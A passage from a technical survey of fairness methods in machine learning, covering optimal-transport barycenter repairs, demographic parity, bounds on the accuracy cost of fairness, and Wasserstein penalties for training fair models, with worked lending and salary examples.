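The repair removed most of the gap in every case, while the error rose by between 14% and 65%. On the youth survey, the barycenter repair had an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.156 and 0.50 for a rival method that constrains the linear model during training. The paper describes moving from the rival to the repair as losing 30% in accuracy to gain 82% in fairness. These percentages refer to different quantities, so comparing them does not show whether the exchange is worthwhile.

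On the law school data, the repair raised the linear model's error by 0.034, which is odd because the model's gap was only 0.15 before the repair. For an exact model with predictions between 0 and 1, the theorem caps the extra error at 0.15 · w_A · w_B. If non-white students make up less than a third of the data, this cap is below 0.034, so some of the increase must come from imperfections in the model or from estimating ranks in a small group, and not from parity itself.

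Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) derive the same repair in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* by minimizing the average squared change to a model's outputs. They test it with more groups, combining sex with age or race, or using several races. They sum the gaps over all pairs of groups, so the table shows their totals divided by the number of pairs.

| Data | Groups | Squared error, before and after | Average gap per pair, before and after |
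|---|---|---|---|
| Youth survey | 4 | 1.210, then 1.374 | 0.33, then 0.05 |
| Crime | 8 | 0.020, then 0.063 | 0.41, then 0.07 |
| Law school | 4 | 0.059, then 0.211 | 0.29, then 0.03 |

On all three datasets, the repair left smaller gaps between groups than the five other fair methods tested. But the error more than tripled on two of them, as the theorem predicts when group membership accounts for much of the variation in a model's predictions. A lender can also accept some disparity to keep accuracy, for instance by capping the distance between any two groups' predictions, as in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*.

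### Yes-or-no decisions

In a loan decision, the model's score estimates the probability that an applicant repays. To achieve parity at every cut-off, *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) and Chiappa and colleagues use the W1 barycenter, which minimizes the weighted sum of W1 distances to the groups' score distributions. If the cut-off is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between a person's old and new scores equals the distance between those scores. Moving scores to the W1 barycenter therefore changes as few decisions as possible on average over cut-offs.

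Like Feldman and colleagues' repair of the inputs, the W1 barycenter takes a median at each rank, here weighted by group size. With two groups of unequal size, it leaves the larger group's predictions unchanged and moves the smaller group's to match their distribution. In the salary example, both groups' medians would be 40,000. The median workers' salaries would change by 2,500 on average, compared with 3,750 under the W2 barycenter, but the payroll would rise.

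Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, instead look for the decision rule with the fewest errors among those that satisfy parity. If an applicant repays with probability 0.7, accepting them is a mistake with probability 0.3, the distance from 0.7 to 1. Refusing them is a mistake with probability 0.7, the distance from 0.7 to 0. Errors are therefore transport costs, and for two classes

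least error with parity = min over q of Σ_s w_s · W1(μ_s, q)

where μ_s is the distribution of repayment probabilities in group s, and q puts all its mass on 0 and 1. With more classes, each person has a vector of probabilities, and the cost is half the sum of absolute differences between that vector and the label assigned. Some people's mass may have to split between two labels, so the rule can involve a coin toss.

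Suppose the scores in the running example are the true probabilities. The best rule without parity accepts scores of 0.5 or more and is wrong for 1/3 of applicants on average. With parity, the lender does best by accepting either the top applicant or the top two from each group, and is wrong for 0.367 of applicants on average. Parity thus adds 0.033 to the error rate of the decisions but only 0.01 to the squared error of the scores. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that their theorem does not give the increase in error rate because it compares a yes-or-no rule with f, which is not itself a yes-or-no rule.

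For two classes, repairing all the scores can lead to the same decisions as tuning a rule to one cut-off. The most accurate rule with parity accepts the same top share of each group. Extending that share by one more rank reduces errors as long as the applicants at that rank repay with an average probability above ½, weighting the groups by size. This average is the W2 barycenter's score at that rank, so cutting the W2-repaired score at ½ gives the most accurate rule. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a wrongful refusal, cutting the same score at 0.8 minimizes the total cost. The W1 barycenter does not have this property when the groups differ in size.

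A lender with accurate probabilities and two classes therefore loses nothing by repairing the whole score with W2. The method of Xian and colleagues is more useful with several classes, because vectors of probabilities have no single ranking. The method changes only the decision, so if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, the groups' rates will still differ. If the scores are inaccurate, the rule still keeps parity, and its extra error is limited by the average difference between the scores and the true probabilities. In experiments, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) finds that this kind of repair also lets the user set the permitted gap directly, whereas adversarial training controls it only through a tuning parameter.

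### Criteria other than parity

The error formula of Le Gouic and colleagues covers any criterion that depends only on how predictions are distributed in each group. If the groups need only have equal average predictions, the repair that adds the least error shifts each group by a constant, and the extra error is w_A · w_B times the squared difference between the averages. The earlier test scores, with means of 550 and 400 and standard deviations of 100 and 50, can serve as predictions for two groups of equal size. Equalizing the averages then adds 5,625 to the error and full parity adds 6,250, so most of the extra error under full parity comes from closing the gap between the averages.

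Equality of opportunity also depends on the true labels, so it does not fit this scheme. Repairing predictions to satisfy it requires labeled data that show how scores are distributed among people who repay. The lender also cannot tell at decision time which applicants will repay, so it has to use one rule for all members of a group.

Chiappa and colleagues also consider causal fairness criteria. In their example, women apply more often than men to college departments that reject most applicants. The college might accept the resulting difference in admission rates, but not a direct effect of sex on admission. Their method predicts each woman's chance of admission as if she were a man with the same qualifications and choice of department. Admission rates may still differ between women and men because their choices of department differ.

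The calculation is harder when sex also affects the inputs. In the Adult income data, Chiappa and colleagues assume that any influence of sex through education is unfair. To estimate what a woman's education would have been if she were a man, they predict education from sex, age and nationality, then add the difference between her actual and predicted education to the prediction for a man of the same age and nationality. This works only if these differences have the same distribution for both sexes, and in real data they don't, because the prediction model is imperfect. The researchers therefore train the model with a penalty that pulls the two distributions toward a W2 barycenter.

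The causal correction alone raised the classification error from 18.3% to 19.5%. Adding the transport penalty raised it to 20.6% but reduced the largest gap between the leftovers' distribution functions from 0.97 to 0.46. The leftovers still depended heavily on sex, so the correction was only partly valid. The correction also relies on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds on the barycenter theorem for regression under causal criteria of this kind.

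### Several sensitive attributes

A lender may want parity for both sex and age. It can treat every combination of the two as a separate group and apply the barycenter repair once. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, object that this makes it hard to prioritize one attribute or to see how the repair affects each. The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added, so some groups contain few people. They propose repairing the predictions for one attribute and then repairing the result for the next, which lets users repair fully for one attribute and only partly for another.

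Fernandes Machado and colleagues implement this repair in the Python package EquiPy. One function learns the groups' distributions from a calibration set, and another repairs new predictions. In their example, a model predicts the logarithm of income from US census data. The largest W1 distance between one ethnic group and the whole population was 0.437, and adding the distance for sex brought the total to 0.783. Repairing for ethnicity raised the squared error only from 0.544 to 0.552. A small minority group would explain why the increase was so small, since the extra error is proportional to w_A · w_B.

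Hu and colleagues claim that the order of the attributes does not matter and that the result always equals the barycenter of all the combinations. A small example contradicts this. Applicants who share two values in the last column are tied after the first repair, and each receives one of the two values at random.

| Applicant | Original score | Repaired for age, then sex | Repaired for sex, then age |
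|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.375 or 0.5 |
| Young man | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| Older man | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.625 |
| Young woman | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 or 0.5 |
| Older woman | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| Older woman | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 or 0.625 |

Repairing for age first and then for sex gives men and women the same scores, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and does the same for the two age groups. Repairing for sex first leaves men with an average score of 0.54 and women with 0.46, because the later repair for age partly undoes the repair for sex. Using the barycenter of the four combinations of age and sex would instead give each combination scores of 0.43 and 0.57 with equal probability.

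The claim relies on the fact that, on a line, a barycenter of barycenters is the overall barycenter. However, the repair for age starts from the score distributions of the young and the old as whole groups, which are mixtures of the men's and women's distributions rather than their barycenters.

Even the better order leaves the combinations unequal. A cut-off at 0.6 accepts one of the two young men and one of the two older women, but neither the older man nor the young woman. The unfairness measure used by Hu and colleagues is still zero, because it adds up the gaps for each attribute separately. Repairing all the combinations together avoids both problems when each combination has enough people. Otherwise, a lender that repairs in sequence should measure the gaps again at the end, for every attribute and for the combinations.

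### Parity only above a cut-off

Sometimes only high predictions matter, as when a hospital uses predicted risk to choose patients for intensive monitoring. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only at cut-offs of α or more, and fix the share p of each group that falls at or below α. The most accurate repair depends on a person's rank within their group:

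- At ranks up to p, the person keeps their own prediction, or gets α if that is lower.
- At ranks above p, the person gets the barycenter's value at that rank, or α if that is higher.

In the running example with α = 0.45 and p = 1/3, group A's scores become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and group B's become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The groups now have equal acceptance rates at every cut-off from 0.45 up, and the extra error is 0.0067, compared with 0.01 for full repair. At a cut-off of 0.3, the lender would still accept two thirds of A and all of B.

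Users without a particular share in mind can let the algorithm choose the p that gives the least error. The remaining gap above α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabeled people in the smallest group, and this again holds for any model and any distribution. Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method with random forests on law school grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. Lowering α raised the error and reduced the overall gap between the groups. The results ranged from those of the unrepaired model to those of the full barycenter repair.

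The method treats people on either side of rank p very differently, so two members of the same group with almost equal predictions can end up far apart. In a simulation, one group had no predictions in a range just below α, while the other had a cluster just above it. The user also has to know in advance which cut-offs will matter.

### When the lender may not use the group

A lender cannot use the barycenter repair without knowing each applicant's group. Zhou and Mareček note in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) that US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. Even if the lender knows the group, giving different scores to applicants with the same inputs may be unlawful.

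Without S, parity adds more error and can produce strange results. Suppose the lender in the running example can use only the original score and must give everyone with the same score the same prediction. The groups share the scores 0.4 and 0.6, so their predictions have the same distribution only if the applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 get the same prediction. The most accurate choice gives both of them 0.5 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. The extra error is 0.03, three times as much as when the lender can use S, and the lowest-scoring applicant in A now ranks above the two who scored 0.4.

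This rule changes the predictions of exactly those people whose scores reveal their group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) characterizes the best predictors of this kind. It reports that they were conjectured to rely implicitly on estimates of S, and that this was later proved for classification. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) shows how to compute such a predictor for regression by minimizing a smooth convex function on unlabeled data, which need not be stored.

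Zhou and Mareček go further and assume that nobody knows the group of any individual in the data. They need only the distributions P_A and P_B of a feature in the wider population, for instance from a census. Their method moves everyone by a single transport plan γ, where γ(x, y) is the share of all people who move from x to y. Of the people at x, a share γ(x, y)/P(x) goes to y, whichever group they belong to. The two groups therefore arrive at y in equal proportions if

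Σ_x γ(x, y) · V(x) = 0, where V(x) = (P_A(x) − P_B(x)) / P(x)

The algorithm adds this condition for every y to the usual requirements on a plan, and solves the problem with updates similar to the Sinkhorn iteration. In the running example, V is 2 at a score of 0.2, zero at 0.4 and 0.6, and −2 at 0.8. The plan must therefore send equal amounts from 0.2 and 0.8 to each new score, which is the same restriction as before. For a partial repair, the sum only has to stay within a tolerance at each y, which keeps the TV distance between the groups to at most half the total of the tolerances.

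Users can choose the target distribution for everyone's scores. Zhou and Mareček give the example of a school whose new exam temporarily lowers scores, most of all for applicants with fewer resources to adapt. Moving the new scores to the old distribution lets the school keep its old cut-off.

The method assumes that the data are an unbiased sample of the population that P_A and P_B describe, but a bank's applicants may not be. If the members of A who apply for loans have higher incomes than A's members in the census, the plan balances distributions that differ from the applicants'. The bank cannot detect the remaining gap without learning some applicants' groups.

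## Working out how much accuracy fairness costs

The barycenter theorem gives the exact minimum increase in squared error that parity requires when the lender knows each applicant's group. Other bounds cover yes-or-no decisions and lenders who are not allowed to use the group, and some require only the recorded outcomes.

### A lower bound from the base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the favorable label, here the share who repay. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier with demographic parity satisfies

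error_A + error_B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

Within a group, the acceptance rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes. Lending to a defaulter raises the acceptance rate and refusing a good borrower lowers it, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, so their base rates can differ by at most the sum of the two error rates.

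Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and a lender must accept the same share of each group. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. A lender who could identify every good borrower would reach the minimum sum at any acceptance rate r from 0.3 to 0.5, with an error rate of r − 0.3 in A (loans to defaulters) and 0.5 − r in B (refusals of good borrowers). If A makes up a tenth of the applicants, this lender minimizes total mistakes by accepting half of each group. The overall error rate is then only 0.02, but A's error rate is 0.2.

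If the acceptance rates differ by Δ, the minimum falls by Δ. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. They trained a network against an adversary that tries to guess sex from the last hidden layer:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
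| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The errors are far above the minimum in every row because the network makes many mistakes even without a fairness constraint. The theorem limits the total error, not the increase, so it can't be used to work out how much parity raises the error of an imperfect model. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.009 to the overall error. A weight of 50 added much more error and almost no further parity, which suggests a problem with the training rather than an unavoidable effect of parity. The sums and differences of the error rates imply that at a weight of 5 women's error rose from 8.0% to about 9.5%, and men's from 19.5% to about 20%.

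Zhao and Gordon also bound the difference between the two error rates by the sum of the TV distance between the groups' inputs, the unpredictable part of each group's labels, and the disagreement between the best rules for the two groups. Matching the groups' representations reduces only the TV term. In the experiment, the difference in error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 whatever the weight.

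### Versions for representations

No classifier built on a representation Z can have a parity gap above the TV distance between the groups' distributions of Z. The bound for representations is therefore

error_A + error_B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B| − TV(Z_A, Z_B)

Zhao and Gordon give two more versions, which use the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances. The squared Jensen–Shannon distance is the average KL divergence from the two groups to their midpoint, and the squared Hellinger distance is ½ Σ (√P_A − √P_B)². If d is either distance,

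error_A + error_B ≥ ½ · (d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Z_A, Z_B))²

The TV version gives no useful bound when the groups' representations differ by at least as much as their base rates. The other two hold only when d(Z_A, Z_B) is no larger than d(Y_A, Y_B). Otherwise, squaring makes the negative difference positive, and the formula would wrongly imply that a perfect classifier is impossible.

For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and identical representations, the TV version gives 0.2, the Jensen–Shannon version 0.015 (in bits) and the Hellinger version 0.011. The weaker versions can help when one base rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the base rates are 0 and 0.2, and Z takes two values, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 in one group and the reverse in the other. The TV distance between the groups' distributions of Z is 0.3, so the TV version gives no information, while the Hellinger version gives 0.006. This value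 is too small to matter, so the TV version is enough in practice.

All three versions are uninformative for the groups whose scores differ by a thousandth, because the TV distance between those groups' score distributions is 1. Matching representations between two populations in domain adaptation has a similar limit.

### The regression version

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extends the bound to predicted numbers. Let e_s be the p-th root of the average of |Ŷ − Y|^p in group s, which is the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the root mean squared error for p = 2. Under parity,

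e_A + e_B ≥ W_p(Y_A, Y_B)

The Wasserstein term compares the groups' recorded outcomes, not their inputs or predictions, so a lender can estimate it before training any model. The distance is not raised to a power, but the errors appear as roots. For yes-or-no labels and p = 1, the distance equals the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof is similar to the previous one. Pairing each person's outcome with their prediction gives a transport plan, so e_s is at least the distance between the distributions of outcomes and predictions in group s. Under parity, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. By the triangle inequality, the sum of e_s over any two groups is therefore at least the distance between their outcome distributions.

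The overall squared error is smallest when the required sum is split as e_A = w_B · W2 and e_B = w_A · W2, where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares. It then equals w_A · w_B · W2², the same value the barycenter theorem gives when the inputs determine the outcomes exactly. In the salary example, where A is a quarter of the workers, the median worker in A moves three times as far as the median worker in B. The smaller group always has the larger error per person. Zhao's bound on the overall root error multiplies the distance by the smaller group's share. For a group of 10% this gives 0.1 · W2, but the true minimum is 0.3 · W2.

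When outcomes are noisy, Zhao bounds the increase in the root errors instead. The bound is the distance between the groups' best predictions, minus any distance that remains between their repaired predictions, minus twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable root errors. In the running example the distance between the best predictions is 0.2, so unavoidable root errors of 0.05 in each group are enough to reduce the bound to zero. The barycenter theorem still gives an extra squared error of 0.01.

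Zhao also states that, without noise, parity increases error more for a predictor that uses the group than for one that does not, on the grounds that parity makes the two sets of allowed predictors the same. The running example contradicts this. If the outcome equals the score, both predictors are perfect without parity, but parity increases the error by 0.01 with access to the group and by 0.03 without it. A predictor with access to the group has more ways to satisfy parity because it can treat two people with the same score differently.

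In Zhao's experiment on law school data, a Wasserstein penalty brought a network's predictions much closer to parity between groups with little change in error. Without the penalty, the error was 0.034, and the shares of the groups' predictions below a given cut-off differed by up to 0.30. With it, the error was 0.030 and the largest difference was 0.12. A stronger penalty gave an error of 0.035 and a largest difference of 0.05. Zhao suspects that the limits placed on the network's weights also reduced overfitting.

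### The frontier for squared error

Often a lender wants to remove only some of the unfairness. Let U be the extra squared error of full parity, Σ w_s · W2(μ_s, ν)², where μ_s is the distribution of the original predictions f in group s and ν is their barycenter. U also works as a measure of unfairness, since it is zero only under parity. To leave a fraction α of it, the best predictor is

g_α = √α · f + (1 − √α) · g_0

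where g_0 is the full barycenter repair. Each prediction moves 1 − √α of the way to its repaired value, and the extra error is

(1 − √α)² · U

The formula follows because, when every prediction moves a fraction t of the way, the squared distances moved and remaining are t² and (1 − t)² times the full squared distance. Setting (1 − t)² = α gives t = 1 − √α.

No predictor with the same remaining unfairness does better. Let the distance between two predictors be the root of their average squared difference, and let g be any predictor whose remaining unfairness is αU. Repairing g fully moves it a distance of √(αU). The repaired predictor satisfies parity, so it lies at least √U from f. By the triangle inequality, g lies at least √U − √(αU) from f, and squaring this bound gives the formula.

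| Unfairness left (squared W2) | Gap left (W2) | Distance moved | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 9% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 68% | 47% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Halving the unfairness loses only 9% as much accuracy as removing it entirely, partly because unfairness is measured as a squared distance. In the salary example, halving it raises A's median to about 32,200 and lowers B's to about 39,300, so the gap falls only from 10,000 to 7,100. Closing half the salary gap would lose a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it.

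In the running example, halving the unfairness moves A's scores to 0.23, 0.43 and 0.63, and B's to 0.37, 0.57 and 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender still accepts the same people. TV rises from 1/3 to 1, as with the halfway repair of the inputs. The change therefore doesn't help someone who cares about one cut-off or about what later users can infer.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves Chzhen and Schreuder's √α rule for parity among people with the same estimated ability. It also gives a cautious procedure for keeping unfairness below a chosen limit when the model's true unfairness is unknown. With the limit set at half the estimated unfairness, the procedure moves predictions about three quarters of the way to the fair ones in large samples. This adds 56% of the squared error that removing all unfairness would add, instead of 9%. On law school data, full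 parity raised the root mean squared error by 5.2%, and parity given ability raised it by 5.4%.

Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, state the same result with roots instead of squares, which makes the frontier a straight line. They measure unfairness by the W2 distances between pairs of groups, and their theorem covers any number of groups and predictions that are vectors. The theorem can fail for three or more groups with vector predictions. For example, three equal groups could each have predictions at two opposite corners of a regular hexagon with sides of 1, with a different pair of corners for each group. Every two groups are then 1 apart, so the theorem gives a root error of 0.58 for removing all unfairness, but moving all three groups to their barycenter gives 0.75. Spreading each corner into a small smooth patch, as the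 theorem's assumptions require, hardly changes these numbers. Measuring unfairness by the distance to the barycenter, as in U, avoids the problem.

### Frontiers computed from data

Exact transport of vectors is expensive, so Xu and Strohmer use affine maps, which only shift, stretch and rotate. These maps need each group's mean and covariance and nothing else. For single numbers, a value x in group s becomes

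m + (σ / σ_s) · (x − m_s)

where m and σ are the weighted averages of the groups' means and standard deviations. The map reaches the exact barycenter when the groups' distributions differ only in location and scale, as two normal distributions do. Otherwise it matches means and spreads but not shapes. Suppose half of group A scores 0 and half scores 1, while B's scores follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (both 0.5). The affine map changes nothing, but a cut-off just above 1 accepts 16% of B and nobody from A.

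Xu and Strohmer apply such maps to the inputs and labels of the training data, so that any model trained on them to estimate an average outcome or a probability lands near the frontier. Moving the data only part of the way gives the intermediate points. In their experiments, the affine version was almost as accurate as repairing predictions with the exact barycenter. Unlike repairing predictions, this approach doesn't need a new set of maps for each model.

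Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, compute the frontier for total variation: the lowest error that any representation allows when the TV distance between the groups is at most γ. They avoid training a representation by proving two facts. In an optimal representation, each value of Z needs to come from at most one kind of input in each group. And two inputs in the same group with the same probability of the favorable label can count as one kind. The search therefore involves only probabilities:

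1. For each group, train a classifier and calibrate it, so that among people given a probability of 0.7 about 70% have the favorable label.
2. Sort each group's probabilities into a histogram.
3. Choose how much of each bar in A to merge with each bar in B, so that the error is as small as possible and TV stays within γ.

For γ = 0, step 3 is an optimal transport problem in which the cost of merging two bars is the error on the merged group. For larger γ the problem is harder, and the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution, so the true frontier can be lower than the computed curve.

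Kozdoba and colleagues computed frontiers for three standard datasets, Health, Crime and Law. The Law curve was nearly flat because the two groups' histograms almost coincide, leaving little unfairness to remove. On Health and Crime, the error depended on γ. Fair normalizing flows, a representation method with proven fairness guarantees, had higher errors than the frontier and covered only part of the range of γ. On Adult, COMPAS and law school admissions, Kozdoba and colleagues compared the frontier with a boosting method that has fairness constraints and with separate cut-offs for each group. Both were clearly less accurate than the frontier at the same parity gap. Published accuracy losses are therefore partly due to the methods used, rather than to parity itself.

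They also prove that this frontier is the same as the one for a single classifier and its parity gap, since a classifier's yes-or-no output is itself a representation. Protecting against every later classifier therefore requires no further loss of accuracy on the label in question, although the resulting representation may be useless for other tasks.

The TV frontier can have a different shape from the one for squared W2. Suppose the scores in the running example are true repayment probabilities. Accepting A's applicant at 0.4 achieves full parity with the smallest increase in error rate, from 0.333 to 0.367. Accepting that applicant with probability ½ halves both the parity gap and the increase in error. When many applicants have scores close to the cut-off, the first changes add less error, and closing half the gap raises the error rate by roughly a quarter as much as full parity does.

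### When the labels are biased

All these estimates measure lost accuracy against recorded labels. Suppose half of each group would repay, but a bank's records wrongly list a fifth of group A as defaulters, so A's recorded repayment rate is 0.3. A lender who accepts exactly the people who would repay satisfies parity and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, however, the lender's error rates are 0.2 in A and zero in B. Their sum equals Zhao and Gordon's minimum, but the whole apparent loss comes from errors in the bank's records.

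The squared-error frontier shows how much bias it takes for a repair to improve accuracy. Suppose predicted salaries in A lie D below those in B at every rank, and a share c of this gap comes from past underpayment. Measured against the salaries people should have had, full repair changes the squared error by

w_A · w_B · D² · (1 − 2c)

Full repair therefore makes predictions more accurate if more than half of the gap is bias, whatever the sizes of the groups. The most accurate point on the frontier moves predictions a fraction c of the way toward full repair. In the salary example with c = 1, full repair raises the error against the records by 18.75 million and lowers the error against fair salaries by the same amount, from 25 million to 6.25 million.

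Zhao cites a 2020 proof by Blum and Stangl that requiring equality of opportunity can recover the best classifier under certain kinds of labeling bias. Suppose half the borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, would repay, but the records show only 20% repaying in A because the bank mislabeled good borrowers at random. A's good borrowers then appear to repay 40% of the time, so an ordinary model refuses them all. Equality of opportunity requires the model to accept recorded repayers at the same rate in both groups. If it accepts all of B's, it must accept all of A's too, and since it can't tell them from A's mislabeled good borrowers, it accepts those as well. But if A were more than five times as large as B, the rule with the fewest recorded errors would satisfy the constraint by refusing everybody.

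Zhao replies that such results do not contradict the lower bounds, which hold for any set of labels, including corrected ones. The objection also depends on knowing the direction and size of the bias. If the records overstate A's outcomes, the true loss of accuracy from parity is larger than the measured one. A lender can get some evidence of the bias by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. If the size of the bias is known, correcting the records is better than imposing parity. In the salary example with c = 1, raising A's salaries by 10,000 removes the error, while the barycenter leaves everyone 2,500 short.

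## Training a representation with a Wasserstein penalty

A developer who controls a model's training can build in fairness by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the difference between the groups. The trained model then doesn't need anyone's group as an input when it makes a decision. The penalty can act on the model's scores or on its internal representation Z, which other people may reuse for their own purposes.

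### Fair representations since 2013

Zemel and colleagues proposed learning fair representations in 2013. Shi and colleagues class that method as distribution matching, which trains the encoder until Z has about the same distribution in every group. Later methods have the same goal but measure the mismatch between groups differently.

Adversarial methods train a second network, the adversary, to predict S from Z, and train the encoder to make those predictions fail. Variational methods compress each input into a random Z and reconstruct the input from it. In 2016, Louizos and colleagues trained such a model with an added penalty on the MMD between the groups' distributions of Z. Gupta and colleagues, among others, limit the mutual information between Z and S.

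A W1 penalty guides the encoder even when the groups are far apart, but a small W1 doesn't prevent someone from recovering the group.

### Penalties on the scores

The simplest penalty compares the groups' scores. Chiappa and colleagues extend the approach of *Wasserstein Fair Classification* to regression and nonlinear models by minimizing

α · (prediction error) + β · Σ_s W2(μ_s, ν)²

where μ_s is the distribution of scores in group s, ν is the barycenter, and α and β set the balance.

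The penalty changes the model by pushing each person's score in a direction determined by the transport plan. Suppose the optimal plan moves an amount π(x, y) from x to y. If the unit cost of that move rises slightly, the total cost rises by π(x, y) times the increase. Rerouting the mass would not reduce this rise to first order, because the plan already minimizes the total cost. Training can therefore hold the plan fixed and sum the derivatives of the individual costs, weighted by the amounts moved.

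In the running example, A's applicant at 0.2 has a third of the group's mass and is matched to 0.3. The applicant's term in the squared W2 distance, ⅓(x − 0.3)², has the derivative ⅔ × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.067, so gradient descent raises the score. The penalty pushes all three applicants in A up and all three in B down by the same amount. Backpropagation then turns these six pushes into changes in the model's weights. Under W1 the derivative would stay at −⅓ until the groups met, however far the applicant had to go.

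Chiappa and colleagues compute the transport plan with the Sinkhorn iteration, which gives each person several destinations. With squared distances, the penalty then pushes each person's representation toward the average of those destinations. They also describe a version by Risser and colleagues for two groups, which computes W2 from the groups' distribution functions and so doesn't need to find a plan.

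The table compares the W2 penalty with an MMD penalty and with the barycenter repair of a finished model. Each entry gives the squared error and the largest difference between two groups' distribution functions, averaged over pairs of groups.

| Data | W2 penalty | MMD penalty | Repair after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth survey | 1.407, gap 0.06 | 1.422, gap 0.06 | 1.374, gap 0.05 |
| Crime | 0.073, gap 0.07 | 0.071, gap 0.07 | 0.063, gap 0.07 |
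| Law school | 0.202, gap 0.08 | 0.215, gap 0.09 | 0.211, gap 0.03 |

The penalties did no better overall than the repair, as the barycenter theorem predicts when the model may use S. A penalty is more useful when the lender cannot use S at decision time, or when the output is a vector with no ranking.

Small batches inflate the penalty. A batch of 128 people with a 10% minority contains about 13 minority members. If both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected W1 between the two samples is about 0.09, even though the true distance is zero. Training can shrink this false gap by squeezing everyone's scores together, which lowers accuracy. Drawing 64 people from each group instead reduces the expected gap to about 0.05.

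### Two networks and a critic

Leteno and colleagues work on text classification, where the output is a label and few datasets record the writer's group. They penalize hidden layers instead of outputs because choosing the highest-scoring class is a discontinuous step with no useful gradient.

A pretrained language model, BERT, turns each text into a vector and stays fixed throughout. Two small networks take this vector as input. One is the classifier, which predicts the label Y. The other, which Leteno and colleagues call the "demonic" model, learns in advance to predict S and then stays frozen. Let Z_Y and Z_S be the last hidden layers of the two networks. The classifier trains to minimize

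prediction loss + β · I_W(Z_Y, Z_S)

where I_W is the Wasserstein dependency measure, the W1 distance between true pairs of the two vectors and pairs matched at random. A third network, the critic, estimates it. Each round of training has two stages:

1. Take a batch of 128 texts and compute Z_Y and Z_S for each. Join the two vectors of the same text to make the true pairs, and shuffle the Z_S vectors among the texts to make the random pairs.
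2. Update the critic to increase the difference between its average output on true pairs and on random pairs. Then clamp each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits its slope. Repeat from step 1 for several batches.
3. Take a new batch and form both kinds of pairs again. Update the classifier to reduce its prediction loss plus β times the critic's difference.
4. Repeat step 3 for several batches, then start the next round.

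With 5 classifier batches per round, 10,000 rounds amount to about 25 passes through the larger of their two datasets. After training, they keep only the classifier, so classifying a new text requires neither S nor the frozen network.

The critic gives each text its own push, as the transport plan does for scores. The push on Z_Y is proportional to the critic's slope at the true pair minus its slope at the random pair. If the critic's slope in Z_Y is the same whatever Z_S is, the two slopes cancel and the penalty doesn't move Z_Y. The penalty therefore acts only on the part of Z_Y that varies together with Z_S.

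### From hidden layers back to labels

Leteno and colleagues prove a chain of bounds that relates independence between hidden vectors to demographic parity, which is the actual goal. The last step is the lemma that I_W(Ŷ, S) is a weighted sum of parity gaps. The other two steps replace S with Ŝ, the frozen network's prediction of S, and the labels with the hidden layers.

Wrong guesses loosen the first of these. With straight-line distances,

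I_W(Ŷ, S) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Ŝ) + 2√2 · P(Ŝ ≠ S)

For two labels and two groups of equal size, this means the parity gap can exceed its estimate by up to four times the frozen network's error rate. That network was 99% accurate on one dataset and 88.5% on the other. At 88.5% accuracy, the gap can exceed its estimate by up to 0.46, so the theorem guarantees very little for that dataset even if the penalty reaches zero.

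The link from hidden layers to labels depends on how confident the networks are. Let the margin of a prediction be the difference between its score and the runner-up's. If the output layers' scores change by at most L per unit of movement in the hidden layers, a small movement cannot overturn a prediction with a large margin. For any margin ξ, let δ be the share of texts for which either network's margin falls short of ξ. Then

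I_W(Ŷ, Ŝ) ≤ (2L/ξ) · I_W(Z_Y, Z_S) · (1 + a logarithmic term) + C · δ

The proof replaces each hard label with a smooth softmax approximation, which gets closer to the hard label as its sharpness increases. Increasing the sharpness also magnifies differences between hidden vectors, and balancing the two effects produces the logarithmic term.

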